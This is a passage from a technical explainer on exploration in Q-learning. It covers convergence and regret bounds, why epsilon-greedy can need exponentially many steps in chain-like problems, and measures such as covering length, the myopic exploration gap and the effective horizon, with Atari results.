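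For a small enough target ξ, the number of steps needed to bring the expected error down to ξ is at most proportional to

(A/ε)^(4r+2)/ξ²

The number r is roughly how many steps it takes to reach any state. Its exact definition uses a policy that can reach every state from every other, modified so that the agent stays where it is with probability 1/2 at each step. After r steps under this modified policy, the agent must have a positive chance of being in any state, wherever it started.

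The dependence on ξ is the same as for a fixed behaviour policy, but the dependence on ε is much worse. The proof has to allow for a misleading Q-table, which leaves the agent to complete a route of r steps by random actions alone. This rarely happens, so learning is slower, which accounts for about r of the powers of A/ε. Most of the other powers come from the small learning rate that the proof needs to control the noise.

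In the corridor, A = 2 and r = 2, so with ε = 0.1 the factor is

(2/0.1)^10 = 20^10 ≈ 10¹³

and halving ε multiplies it by 1,024. In a similar corridor of 11 cells, r would be 10 and the factor about 4 × 10⁵⁴.

These figures are upper bounds, so Q-learning may converge faster than they suggest. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that has learned to prefer moving right still updates its least visited entry every 62 steps on average. The corridor is deterministic, so with α = 0.5 a few thousand steps are enough for an accurate table. The bound has to hold for the worst problem with a given r, and the proof may be loose even there. But Nanda and Chen's simulations confirm that Q-learning converges more slowly when its own table guides exploration than under a fixed exploring policy.

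### Accurate values against good behaviour

The advantage of letting the table guide behaviour is that the agent earns more as the table improves. For rewards between −1 and 1, Nanda and Chen bound the expected squared loss in value from the agent's current policy, exploration included, by

12γ²/(1−γ)² × (expected squared error of the table) + 12ε²/(1−γ)⁴ + 3τ²v²/(1−γ)²

where the loss is the largest over all state-action pairs and v is a constant equal to log A for ordinary softmax. The first term is the cost of wrong values, the second of random actions and the third of softmax choices that aren't quite greedy.

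Lowering ε and τ reduces the last two terms, but the table then takes longer to become accurate, so the first term stays large for longer. Switching exploration off after training removes the last two terms.

The formula is a better guide to the direction of the trade-off than to its size. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the term for random actions alone implies a loss of about 35, but no policy can lose more than 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the corridor, an agent with a perfect table and ε = 0.1 loses less than 0.02.

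### Regret without optimism

A bound on the final error does not limit how much reward the agent loses while learning. In February 2026, Singh and colleagues published what they describe as the first regret bounds for Q-learning in discounted problems with its update rule unchanged. At each step, they measure how far the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on falls short of the optimal value of the current state. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over N steps, multiplied by 1−γ to put the loss on the scale of a single reward.

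Most earlier bounds for this setting relied on *optimism*, which means raising the estimated value of actions the agent has rarely tried. Optimistic methods achieve regret of order √N, sometimes only after a start-up period.

Singh and colleagues first analysed pure softmax with a temperature that falls as 1/log n at step n. Their regret bound depends on the smallest gap in value between the best action and a worse one in any state. As in bandits, the temperature can fall too fast or too slowly, and a small gap leaves only a narrow range of suitable rates. For the corridor, where the smallest gap is 0.081 and γ = 0.9, the best exponent of N their formula gives is about 0.9995, so the bound is almost linear.

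Adding uniformly random actions removes the gap from the exponent. With ε falling roughly as 1/n^0.1 and α as 1/n^0.9, Singh and colleagues proved regret of order

N^(9/10 + 2e)/(1−γ)³

with high probability, ignoring logarithms. The temperature falls as 1/n^e, and e can be any positive number below 0.05, so the exponent can be as close to 9/10 as the designer likes.

Total loss that grows as N^(9/10) is sublinear, so the average loss per step tends to zero, but extremely slowly. Cutting the average to a tenth takes 10 billion times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many if the total grows as √N. After a million steps, leaving out constants, the total loss is about 250,000 at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. The schedule also keeps the agent exploring, with ε still about 0.25 after a million steps and 0.1 after 10 billion.

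N^(9/10) is an upper bound, so random exploration may be faster than this. Epsilon-greedy can achieve T^(2/3) in bandits, but Singh and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning can match that rate or whether having many states makes it impossible.

They describe their rule as effectively epsilon-greedy, with softmax added for purely technical reasons. That is true if the temperature falls fast enough, but the schedule with the best exponent lowers it so slowly that it is still above 0.5 after a million steps. At that point, with a perfect table in the corridor, a greedy choice would always move right from cell 1, while the softmax part would do so at most about 54% of the time.

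### Exact epsilon-greedy

Nanda and Chen also smooth the greedy step, and their bound goes to infinity as τ goes to zero. They knew of no finite-time analysis of Q-learning with exact epsilon-greedy and left one for future work.

The obstacle is that exact epsilon-greedy can change its behaviour abruptly. Suppose two actions have entries of 0.500 and 0.501, and an update raises the first to 0.502. With ε = 0.1, the probability of choosing the first action jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. If the agent instead uses softmax with τ = 0.1 for its non-random choices, the probability only rises from about 0.498 to 0.502. Both proofs compare how the agent moves under two slightly different tables, and require small changes in the table to have small effects. Nearly equal entries can keep swapping order, so the jumps may continue for a long time.

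The asymptotic theorem covers exact epsilon-greedy but does not guarantee a rate of convergence. For discounted tabular Q-learning on a single unbroken run, proving such a guarantee still appears to be an open problem in late 2026.

The closest later work is by Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*. They study the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, and penalise the agent for straying from a reference policy that is known to move through all the states. The agent also learns from a single run, but it updates the table only after collecting a set number of transitions from every state-action pair, and keeps its policy fixed until then so that the policy doesn't change at every step. The penalty again makes the choice of action smooth, and the table approaches the values of the penalised problem, which can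 differ from those of the original.

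## Why random exploration can take exponentially long

Nanda and Chen's bound for an agent whose policy changes during learning grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to cross the environment. Their proof may be loose, but no better proof could remove the exponential growth, because in some very small environments epsilon-greedy needs exponentially many steps to reach its first reward.

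The standard example is a chain of N states with two actions. *Advance* moves the agent to the next state, and *return* takes it back to state 1, where it started. Advancing from state N gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent back to state 1. Every other step gives 0, so the best policy is to advance every time.

A wrong move sets the agent back one cell in the corridor but all the way to the start in the chain. This makes little difference when the corridor and chain are short. An agent that flips a coin at each step needs 12 steps on average to leave the three-cell corridor and 14 to reach the reward in a chain of three states. With 20 cells or states, the averages are 420 and about 2.1 million.

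### The wait for the first reward

Let p be the chance of advancing at each step, and let Eₖ be the average number of steps until the agent has advanced k times in a row. It first has to advance k−1 times in a row, which takes Eₖ₋₁ steps on average. Then it takes one more step. With probability p this step completes the run, and otherwise the agent is back in state 1 and has to start again. Therefore

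Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ

which rearranges to Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p. Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives 1/p, then 1/p + 1/p², and for the whole chain

1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^N = (p^−N − 1)/(1 − p)

At p = 1/2, the average is 2,046 steps for N = 10 and 2,097,150 for N = 20. Each extra state roughly doubles that average, although the Q-table for 20 states has only 40 entries.

Counting attempts gives the same answer. An attempt starts in state 1 and succeeds with probability p^N, so for N = 10 an average of 1,023 attempts fail before the first success. Each failure ends with one return, and half of all steps are returns, so the average total is 2,046 steps.

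If only one of A actions advances, a uniformly random agent has p = 1/A. With four actions, a chain of 10 states takes about 1.4 million steps. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls this structure a "keylock" and states the general result: in some problems with S states, epsilon-greedy has at least an even chance of needing on the order of A^S exploratory actions to find a good policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* points out that this kind of failure differs from the one in bandits, where epsilon-greedy is wasteful but still useful.

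### Why ε makes no difference at first

The formula contains p but not ε, and ε has no effect on p until the first reward. As in the corridor, every Q-value stays at zero until then, so the greedy actions are tied and the agent picks among them at random. Exploratory actions are also random, so an agent with ε = 0.01 behaves the same as one with ε = 1, and both have p = 1/2.

The agent also learns nothing from failed attempts. After a million unsuccessful steps in the chain of 20 states, its table is still all zeros, and the expected wait from state 1 is still 2.1 million steps.

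*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* makes the same argument for an episodic version called the combination lock. At each step in the first half of an H-step episode, only one action is right, and any mistake sends the agent to states that give no reward for the rest of the episode. With A actions and all entries starting at zero, Q-learning and SARSA both need on the order of A^(H/2) episodes before any entry changes. With four actions and 20 steps, this is about a million episodes. Softmax exploration takes as long, because equal entries give every action the same probability at any temperature.

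A larger reward at the far end would not shorten the wait, because the agent has to find the reward before its size can matter. *Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes from the Technion, sets the reward at 1,000 and still gets an average of (2/ε)^N attempts. That figure assumes the agent advances only through its random draws, so it is too high when the Q-table starts at zero and ties are broken at random.

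If a program breaks ties by taking the first action in its list, the order of the list matters greatly. With ε = 0.1 and N = 10, the agent needs about 10¹³ steps if "return" comes first, but only about 13 if "advance" does. The result of a test on a chain can therefore depend more on the order in which a programmer listed the actions than on the learning algorithm.

### A small reward for turning back

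Now suppose that every return gives a reward of 0.01. With γ = 0.9 and N = 10, always advancing is still much better, worth about 0.59 from state 1 compared with 0.1 for always returning. But the agent soon discovers the small reward, and its entries for returning rise towards 0.1. Until it finds the far end, its entries for advancing can approach only 0.09, the value of advancing once without reward and then always returning.

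Once the agent has learned this much, returning is the greedy action in every state, and p is no longer 1/2. The agent advances only when it draws a random action and that action happens to be "advance", so

p = ε/2

With ε = 0.1, p falls to 0.05, and the expected wait for N = 10 is about 10¹³ steps, or about four months at a million steps per second. The agent might still get lucky early on, while some of its entries are tied, but after that every greedy choice undoes its progress.

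Here a larger ε does help:

| ε | Chance of advancing | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 million | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2,046 | 2.1 million |

Raising ε can shorten the wait only to what it would be under uniformly random actions. Even at ε = 1, when the agent ignores its table and chooses every action at random, the wait still doubles with every extra state.

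Lowering ε over time makes exploration even slower. Suppose ε = 0.9/n(s), which satisfies the GLIE conditions, and returning is the greedy action everywhere. In its first million visits to state 1, the agent advances about 6.5 times, so it reaches state 3 about once. After a trillion visits, it has reached state 2 about 13 times and state 3 once or twice. The number of arrivals at each state grows only logarithmically with the number at the previous state. The schedule guarantees infinitely many visits to the far end, but the first would take impractically long.

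An agent that keeps returning may be following the better policy. In a chain of 50 states with γ = 0.9, always advancing is worth only about 0.006 from state 1, so returning for 0.1 is better. A designer who wants the agent to reach the far end then has to raise γ, because more exploration won't change which policy is better.

### Whitehead's analysis

The chain is an extreme case because a single mistake wipes out all progress. Whitehead (1991), in *Complexity and Cooperation in Q-Learning*, found that search can take exponential time even when a mistake costs only one step. The result depends on several assumptions, which Whitehead sets out in a companion paper:

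- Actions are deterministic, and the agent can undo each one with a single action.
- No state is more than k steps from the goal. All states nearer than k have the same number of actions that lead closer to the goal, the same number that lead further away and the same number that leave the distance unchanged. At distance k, the actions that would lead further away leave the distance unchanged.
- The agent receives a reward only on entering the goal.
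- The table starts at zero.

Whitehead's word for state spaces that satisfy the first two conditions is *homogeneous*. The zeros make the search unbiased, since the agent chooses uniformly at random until it first stumbles on the goal. In a homogeneous space, only the distance from the goal matters, so the search reduces to a random walk on a line. Write P₊ for the chance that a random action leads away from the goal, given that it changes the distance at all. If no action leaves the distance unchanged, except at the outer edge, then an agent that starts 10 steps from the goal needs on average the following numbers of steps:

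| P₊ | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 310 | 910 | 1,910 |
| 0.55 | 2,500 | 1.1 million | 25 billion |

The goal is the same distance away in every column, and only the amount of space behind the agent differs. When P₊ is above 1/2, the agent drifts outwards and spends nearly all its time far from the goal. The wait then grows roughly as (P₊/(1 − P₊))^k. At 1/2 it grows in proportion to k, and below 1/2 it levels off.

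Whitehead expected P₊ to exceed 1/2 in many interesting problems. A robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will far more often do something useless or harmful than something helpful. The argument is plausible but rests on examples, and Whitehead concedes that engine building is not homogeneous. The chain isn't homogeneous either, because the agent cannot undo a return in one step, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though the *Efficient Exploration* notes credit Whitehead with the chain example. The theorem and the chain both involve random actions that tend to carry the agent away from the reward.

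The exponential result depends on the assumption about starting values. Koenig and Simmons (1993) replied in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a simple change to the starting values or the task representation makes such problems tractable.

### Undirected and directed exploration

The distinction between undirected and directed exploration comes from Thrun's *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Epsilon-greedy and softmax are both undirected. In the chain, an agent that uses either one tries returning from state 1 for the thousandth time as readily as it tries something new. Thrun and Moller write in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments* that such exploration "happens by chance" and that the agent wastes much of its time in regions it already knows well.

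Their experiment with a simulated robot resembles the chain. The robot had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal, and it returned to the start whenever it hit the obstacle or a wall. Under random exploration, it crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs. When it sought out places where it expected its predictions to be poor, while avoiding expected penalties, it crashed in about 4,000 of 15,000 runs. The robot learned with neural networks rather than a Q-table, so the experiment compares exploration methods and doesn't test Q-learning's update.

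Keeping a record is not enough by itself. Suppose an agent in the chain always takes the action it has tried less often in its current state. It still turns back about half the time in every state, so it still needs on the order of 2^N steps. Dearden, Friedman and Russell distinguish between local and global exploration in *Bayesian Q-learning*. A local method uses only information about the current state, whereas a global one can choose an action because it leads towards unexplored states later. Only a global method would lead the agent through nine familiar states in order to try something new in the tenth.

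### Three causes of slow learning

An agent that does badly in the chain may have one of three problems, which are easy to confuse because they all look like a failure to explore.

The agent may never have found the reward. In the original chain of 20 states, every entry in the table is still zero because the agent has not yet seen a reward to learn from.

Alternatively, the agent may have found the reward, but the value spreads back too slowly to change its behaviour. After the first success with N = 10, only the entry for advancing from state 10 is above zero, and the agent still chooses at random in the other nine states. The entry for state 9 can rise only when the agent next moves from state 9 to state 10. That requires nine advances in a row, which takes 1,022 steps on average. The entry for state 8 then takes another 510 steps, and so on back to state 1. Spreading the value back takes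 about 2,000 steps in total, about as long as finding the reward.

An agent that stored the successful run could avoid nearly all of this second delay by replaying the run once backwards. Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, tested backward updates on a chain of 20 states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. They changed only the order of updates in an algorithm that explores by randomising its value estimates. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the optimal policy 100%, the average reward rose from 22% to 44%. In a combination lock it rose from 10% to 22%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the benefit there is uncertain.

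A smaller, nearer reward can also keep the agent from reaching a larger one. Dearden and colleagues tested for this on a chain of five states, taken from earlier work by Meuleau and Bourgine. Returning to the start gives a reward of 2, advancing at the far end gives 10, and with probability 0.2 the agent slips and does the opposite of what it chose. An agent that chooses by coin flip finds the large reward fairly quickly, after 62 steps on average. An agent that always chooses to return advances only by slipping and needs about 3,900.

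Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Q-learning with epsilon-greedy on this chain for eight phases of 1,000 steps. In the last phase it earned 1,602 on average, while the optimal policy earned 3,677. Always choosing to return earns about 1,600, so Q-learning had evidently settled on the small reward. Strens used an exploration rate of at most 0.02 and lowered it to zero, which made a later switch to the larger reward unlikely. But even when Dearden and colleagues tuned their settings for each task, their version of epsilon-greedy earned only 1,611 in its second 1,000 steps, and softmax earned 1,623.

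In practice the causes can overlap. Dearden and colleagues also used a task with two five-step loops that meet at the starting state. One loop gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does after entering it. The other gives 2, but a wrong action on the way sends the agent back to the start. The agent can settle on the smaller reward before the value of the larger one has spread back to the start. In the second thousand steps, epsilon-greedy earned 198 in their experiment, just under the 200 available from the poorer loop, and 392 out of a possible 400 in Strens's version. Both used the same exploration rule, so the outcome must depend on details such as the learning rate and the schedule for ε.

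The log of rewards often shows which problem an agent has. If it contains only zeros, the agent has not found the reward. A few large rewards with no change in behaviour afterwards suggest that their value is spreading back slowly to earlier states. A steady stream of small rewards suggests that the agent has learned to collect a nearby reward, but the log can't show whether a better one exists.

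### What each remedy can address

| Remedy | Reward not yet found | Value spreads back slowly | Nearer reward holds the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ε | No, if the table is all zeros | No | Partly, up to the uniform rate |
| Replay or backward updates | No | Yes | Only after the agent finds the far reward |
| Planning towards known rewards with a learned model | No | Yes | Only after the agent finds the far reward |
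| Critic who rates each action | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the critic's reward outweighs the nearer one |
| Global directed exploration | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |

Replay and planning have the same limitation. If none of a million stored transitions includes a reward, every Q-table entry stays at zero however often the agent replays them. Whitehead notes that a learned model is likewise useless for reaching a goal until the agent has been there once.

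Whitehead's own remedy was to have others help the agent. A critic watches the agent and rewards each good action immediately, so the agent doesn't have to reach the goal to learn which way to go. Under the assumptions above, the expected search time then grows at most in proportion to k times the number of states. Occasional feedback is enough, although the bound grows as feedback becomes rarer. Watching a skilled agent also removes the exponential wait, provided the learner starts again whenever it has wandered for too long.

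Sharing experience among inexperienced agents helps much less. If n of them share everything they observe, the time to the first success falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. A thousand coin-flipping agents would reach the end of the 20-state chain after about 2,100 steps each, which is still about 2.1 million steps in total. Each state added to the chain would double the number of agents needed to keep the wait the same.

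## When random exploration is good enough

Whitehead showed in 1991 that random exploration can take exponentially long, yet epsilon-greedy has stayed in common use, partly because it is convenient. It needs only the current estimates and a random draw. Exploration methods with good worst-case guarantees become very hard to compute once a neural network replaces the table, as Dann, Mansour and colleagues point out in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022). Epsilon-greedy has also lasted because it works on many tasks. These tasks differ from the chain because random moves carry the agent around fairly evenly or because rewards along the way let it improve a few steps at a time.

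### When random moves reach every state

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, consider an agent that runs Q-learning while taking uniformly random actions for a fixed number of steps, and acts greedily from then on. This is epsilon-greedy with ε = 1 at first and 0 afterwards. The length of the random phase depends on the *covering length*, L, which is the number of steps the agent needs to have at least a 50% chance of trying every action in every state, from any starting state. Even-Dar and Mansour had already bounded Q-learning's learning time by a power of L, so if L grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the learning time does too.

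Let w(s) be the share of its steps that a random walk spends in state s in the long run, and let w_min be the smallest of these shares. Liu and Brunskill prove that L is at most

8A log(4SA) × [2 log(2/w_min) / log(2/(2−κ)) + 1] × (the sum of 1/w(s) over all states)

The number κ is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the walk's transition probabilities. It is close to zero when the state space has a bottleneck, meaning that the walk spends much of its time in each of two regions but rarely crosses between them. Random exploration therefore takes polynomial time if neither w_min nor κ is exponentially small.

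w_min is much smaller in the chain than in the corridor. A coin-flipping agent that restarts after each exit is in the last cell of a 20-cell corridor on one step in 210, but in the last state of a 20-state chain on only one step in about 1.05 million.

Random exploration is guaranteed not to leave any state rarely visited if a problem has what Liu and Brunskill call *locally symmetric actions*. This means that, for any two states, the actions that can lead from one to the other pair off with actions that lead back with the same probability. In a grid, for example, moving left undoes moving right. With this symmetry, a random walk in s is as likely to move to s′ as a walk in s′ is to move to s. If the walk is equally likely to be in any state, the flows between each pair of states cancel, so it is still equally likely to be in any state after the next step.

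If the random policy visits every state-action pair equally often in the long run, its coverage is 1/(SA), the highest possible. The agent may still take a long time to spread out from its starting point, because a symmetric environment can have bottlenecks, such as a door between two rooms that opens on one try in a million from either side. But if moves are deterministic and every state can be reached, κ is at least 2/(SA)², so the bound is polynomial.

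Most grid worlds, including those with several rooms, have locally symmetric actions. So does a version of Taxi, in which the agent fetches a passenger in a 5 × 5 grid. Liu and Brunskill extend the argument to a much simplified version of the Atari game Pong. They treat all the frames between two hits as one state, defined by the ball's angle of arrival, and ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the field. If the opponent's reply depends only on the angle it receives, the player can always hit the ball so as to bring back the previous angle.

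Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, is more like the chain. The player must guide an explorer through a series of rooms full of traps, and dying puts the explorer back at the start. Pong restarts too, but its restarts are spread more evenly over the states.

The theorem is more useful for separating easy problems from hopeless ones than for estimating training time. For an open 10 × 10 grid with four moves, the bound on L is about 2 billion steps, although a random walk would probably try every move in every cell within a few thousand. The theorem also doesn't account for rewards. Suppose every advance in the chain gave an immediate reward. A random walk would still take exponentially long to reach the far end, but an epsilon-greedy agent would quickly learn to advance from state 1, then from state 2, and so on, and would soon stop behaving like a random walk.

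### The myopic exploration gap

An agent can improve without ever seeing the states the optimal policy visits. Its exploration only needs to sample some better policy reasonably often. Dann and colleagues quantify this for each greedy policy the agent might have.

The analysis covers episodes of H steps with a total reward between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent refits all its estimates to all the data so far, then plays the episode with epsilon-greedy. This is closer to Q-learning with unlimited replay than to the one-step update, so the analysis does not cover the slow spread of values from state to state.

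Let π be the current greedy policy and π′ any other policy, and write V for a policy's expected reward per episode. Let c be the smallest number, at least 1, for which the exploring agent visits every state-action pair at least 1/c times as often as π′ does, and at least 1/c times as often as π does, at each step of the episode. The *myopic exploration gap* of π is the largest value, over all choices of π′, of

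[V(π′) − V(π)] / √c

Detecting a difference of D between two averages takes on the order of 1/D² samples. If only about one episode in c is informative, the agent needs on the order of c/D² episodes. This equals 1 divided by the square of the gap because the gap is D divided by the square root of c.

In the worst case the gap is tiny. Epsilon-greedy carries out any given sequence of H actions with probability at least (ε/A)^H, so c is at most (A/ε)^H. Dann and colleagues print this limit inverted, as (ε/A)^H, which can't be right because c is at least 1. They are correct, however, that the gap is at least (ε/A)^(H/2) times the amount by which π falls short of the optimal policy.

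They prove that the number of episodes in which the greedy policy is more than ξ below optimal is at most of order

H²d / gap²

ignoring logarithms, where the gap is the smallest for any such policy. The number d measures the complexity of the estimates and is at most about SA for a table. They also construct problems in which epsilon-greedy needs at least on the order of S/gap² episodes, so no proof could remove the dependence on the gap.

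Random exploration works well when actions have little influence on where the agent goes next, or none, as in a bandit. If no next state is more than 1 + 1/H times as likely under one action as under another, c is at most about 2.7A/ε. With four actions and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 109, however long the episodes are.

The same analysis gives a bound on regret. Suppose the gap is at least of order (ε/A)^(h/2) times the policy's shortfall, where h is roughly the number of exploratory actions the agent must get right in one episode to improve. With the best fixed ε, regret over T episodes is then at most of order T^((h+1)/(h+2)). For h = 1 this is T^(2/3), the rate for epsilon-greedy in bandits. For h = 13 it is T^(14/15). Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10,000 and about 400,000. A designer would have to know h to choose ε well.

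### Three gridworlds that differ only in their rewards

Dann and colleagues illustrate the gap with a grid in which the agent has 13 steps to reach a goal, just enough if it makes no detour. They keep the layout and the optimal policy the same and change only the smaller rewards.

In the first version, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Many poor policies then have a gap of only ½(ε/A)^(H/2), because the agent has to follow the entire route correctly in one episode before it learns anything.

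The second version adds "breadcrumbs", which are rewards of 1/(2H) every B steps along the shortest route. An agent that already collects the first two breadcrumbs needs at most B correct moves to reach the third. Its greedy policy then reaches the third, and the agent can look for the fourth. The gap of every suboptimal policy is now at least (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2), with B in the exponent instead of H.

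In the third version, the breadcrumbs lead into the wrong corner, and the agent learns to follow them as quickly as before. Once it collects them all, it can improve only by reaching the goal, and the gap drops back to ½(ε/A)^(H/2). In the chain, the small reward for returning had the same effect.

With four actions, ε = 0.1 and a breadcrumb every three steps, 1/gap² comes to:

| Rewards | 1/gap² |
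|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| Breadcrumbs towards the goal | at most 43 million |
| Breadcrumbs away from it, while some remain uncollected | at most 43 million |
| Breadcrumbs away from it, once the agent collects them all | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

These are worst-case figures, not forecasts of training time. For instance, an agent with a table of zeros breaks ties at random, so in the first version it would need at most about 4¹³ episodes, or 67 million, to reach the goal by chance. The ratio between the rows is what matters. Frequent rewards help if they lead the agent toward the goal, but otherwise they only hide the problem until later.

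Adding breadcrumbs can also accidentally change which policy is best. *Potential-based reward shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential at each step to that step's reward. If the potential is 0 at the start and end of an episode, the additions cancel, and every policy earns the same total as before.

But the myopic exploration gap in a tabular problem depends on rewards only through these totals, so this kind of shaping leaves it unchanged. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that this seems odd, since practitioners often report that shaping helps. They attribute the benefit to the starting values. Without discounting, shaping lowers every action value in state s by Φ(s), so a table of zeros in the shaped problem is equivalent to a table that starts at Φ(s) in the original. A good potential gives the agent better initial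 guesses, which it could also have had without shaping.

### Acting well by assuming random play

Covering length and the myopic exploration gap were both introduced without a large test against real training runs. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) ran such a test for several measures of this kind. They used 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks, each lasting at most 200 steps: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 small gridworlds. They enumerated every state of every task, tens of millions in some cases, to compute the theoretical bounds exactly. They also ran two standard algorithms for 5 million steps each. A deep Q-network found an optimal policy in 117 tasks, and PPO, which adjusts a randomised policy directly instead of learning action values, did so in 95.

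The tables also showed that in 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under the uniformly random policy, that is, the action that would be best if it behaved randomly from then on. PPO succeeded in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The random policy's values are easy to learn, because an agent can try an action, play randomly to the end of the episode and average the results over many episodes. In many tasks, these values rank actions in the same order as the optimal values do. For example, moving closer to an exit improves the chances of reaching it even for an agent that moves randomly afterward.

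Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm on this observation. From the current state, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play, and repeats this m times. It commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With H steps per episode, the total cost is

H² × A^k × m = H² × A^(k + log_A m)

The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of k + log_A m at which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It replaces H in the exponent of the worst-case sample complexity.

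In a chain of 10 states with 10-step episodes, an agent that advances first and then chooses between the two actions with equal probability reaches the reward with probability 1/512. If it returns first, it can't reach the reward. The random policy's values therefore favour advancing, so k = 1 is enough, but the agent needs on the order of 512 trials to detect the difference. The effective horizon is about 1 + log₂ 512 = 10, the full length of the episode. If every advance gave a reward of 1, a few dozen trials would be enough. A few dozen would also be enough if the agent received the total of those rewards at the end, because random play to the end of the episode would still include it.

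The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives an upper bound of about 184 million steps, compared with roughly 10²⁵ in the worst case. Both deep learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

For the deep Q-network, the measures performed as follows:

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with steps needed | Typical error factor | Correct on success or failure |
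|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.15 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 76% |
| Covering length | 0.27 | 3.9 million | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.74 | 67 | 86% |
| PPO's steps on the same task | 0.77 | 2.3 | 99% |

In the first two columns, which cover only tasks that the network solved, the effective horizon ranks difficulty almost as well as another deep learning algorithm's results do, and far better than covering length. In the last column, covering length does about as well as the effective horizon, and predicting success on every task would already be right 75% of the time. For PPO, the effective horizon clearly beat covering length on this measure too, by 86% to 72%. The comparison omits the myopic exploration gap because Laidlaw and colleagues regard the resulting bounds as impractical and often vacuous.

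The evidence on reward shaping is weaker than the effective horizon paper suggests. The researchers trained PPO and a deep Q-network on 77 shaped versions of the gridworlds and compared the change in training time with the change that the effective horizon predicts. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for the deep Q-network. A simpler measure, which ignores rewards beyond a short planning window, reached 0.70 for the deep Q-network. The effective horizon's predictions for that network were typically off by a factor of 12, whereas assuming that shaping changes nothing was off by a factor of only 1.9. That fits rather well with the argument that shaping does little for epsilon-greedy exploration itself.

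The main pattern seems to hold even when the environment is random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values earned at least 95% of the best possible return. An algorithm that explores only by random play and fits a neural network to the results solved 85% of the tasks that both the deep Q-network and PPO solved, and none of the tasks on which both failed.

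The deep learning algorithms therefore probably succeed on the same tasks for similar reasons, though an association isn't proof. Calculating the effective horizon also requires the complete table of transitions, so a designer can use it to explain a success afterwards but not to predict whether epsilon-greedy will be good enough.

### The deep Q-network and Montezuma's Revenge

The success of the deep Q-network, which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, made epsilon-greedy the default in deep reinforcement learning. The network receives the last few screen images of an Atari game and outputs an estimated value for each joystick action. The team trained it with experience replay and computed targets from an older copy of the network. Both measures made learning steadier, but neither guarantees convergence.

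The deep Q-network (DQN) for Atari games used plain epsilon-greedy exploration. ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed at 0.1 for the rest of training. With the same settings for all 49 games, DQN reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while the tester scored 4,367.

Later methods did much better on that game, mostly by giving up undirected exploration. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) collect the published scores in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Three methods that give the agent a bonus for novelty scored 8,152, 9,429 and about 14,500. Go-Explore, which saves the states it has reached and later continues from them, scored 43,791 without game-specific knowledge. The scores come from different papers with different training budgets, and Go-Explore explored a version of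 the game without randomness, so small differences mean little.

Mhammedi and Cohan's own method averaged 196,312 with random repetition of actions switched on. It runs many copies of the game in parallel. When the character in one copy dies, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of the highest-scoring survivor, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar state. At regular intervals it moves all the copies in a group to the best position found. This search found action sequences that scored 98,249 on average. A second phase then trained a network to play from the normal starting position by first starting it near the end of each successful sequence, then at progressively earlier points.

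The copies choose their actions at random. They explore better than the deep Q-network because of where those random actions begin. In the 20-state chain, a coin-flipping agent that could go back to the furthest state it had reached would need two tries per state, or 40 steps instead of 2.1 million. However, the starting points have to be chosen well. When Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using unfamiliarity to select the copies, exploration failed.

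The method used 400 million frames for each search and far more to train the network. It also requires a simulator that can restore any earlier state, which a physical robot doesn't have.

### Holding a random action for several steps

Each copy in this search picks an action and mostly keeps to it for 3 to 20 steps, instead of drawing a new random action at every step. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney et al., 2020) makes the same change to epsilon-greedy. When the agent explores, it draws a random action and a random duration, and repeats the action for that long.

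Moves drawn independently at each step tend to cancel out. An agent that flips a coin at every step needs 420 steps on average to leave a 20-cell corridor. If it holds each choice for 20 steps, a single draw of "right" takes it to the exit, and the average falls to 40. In the chain of 20 states, the same change cuts the average from 2.1 million steps to 40.

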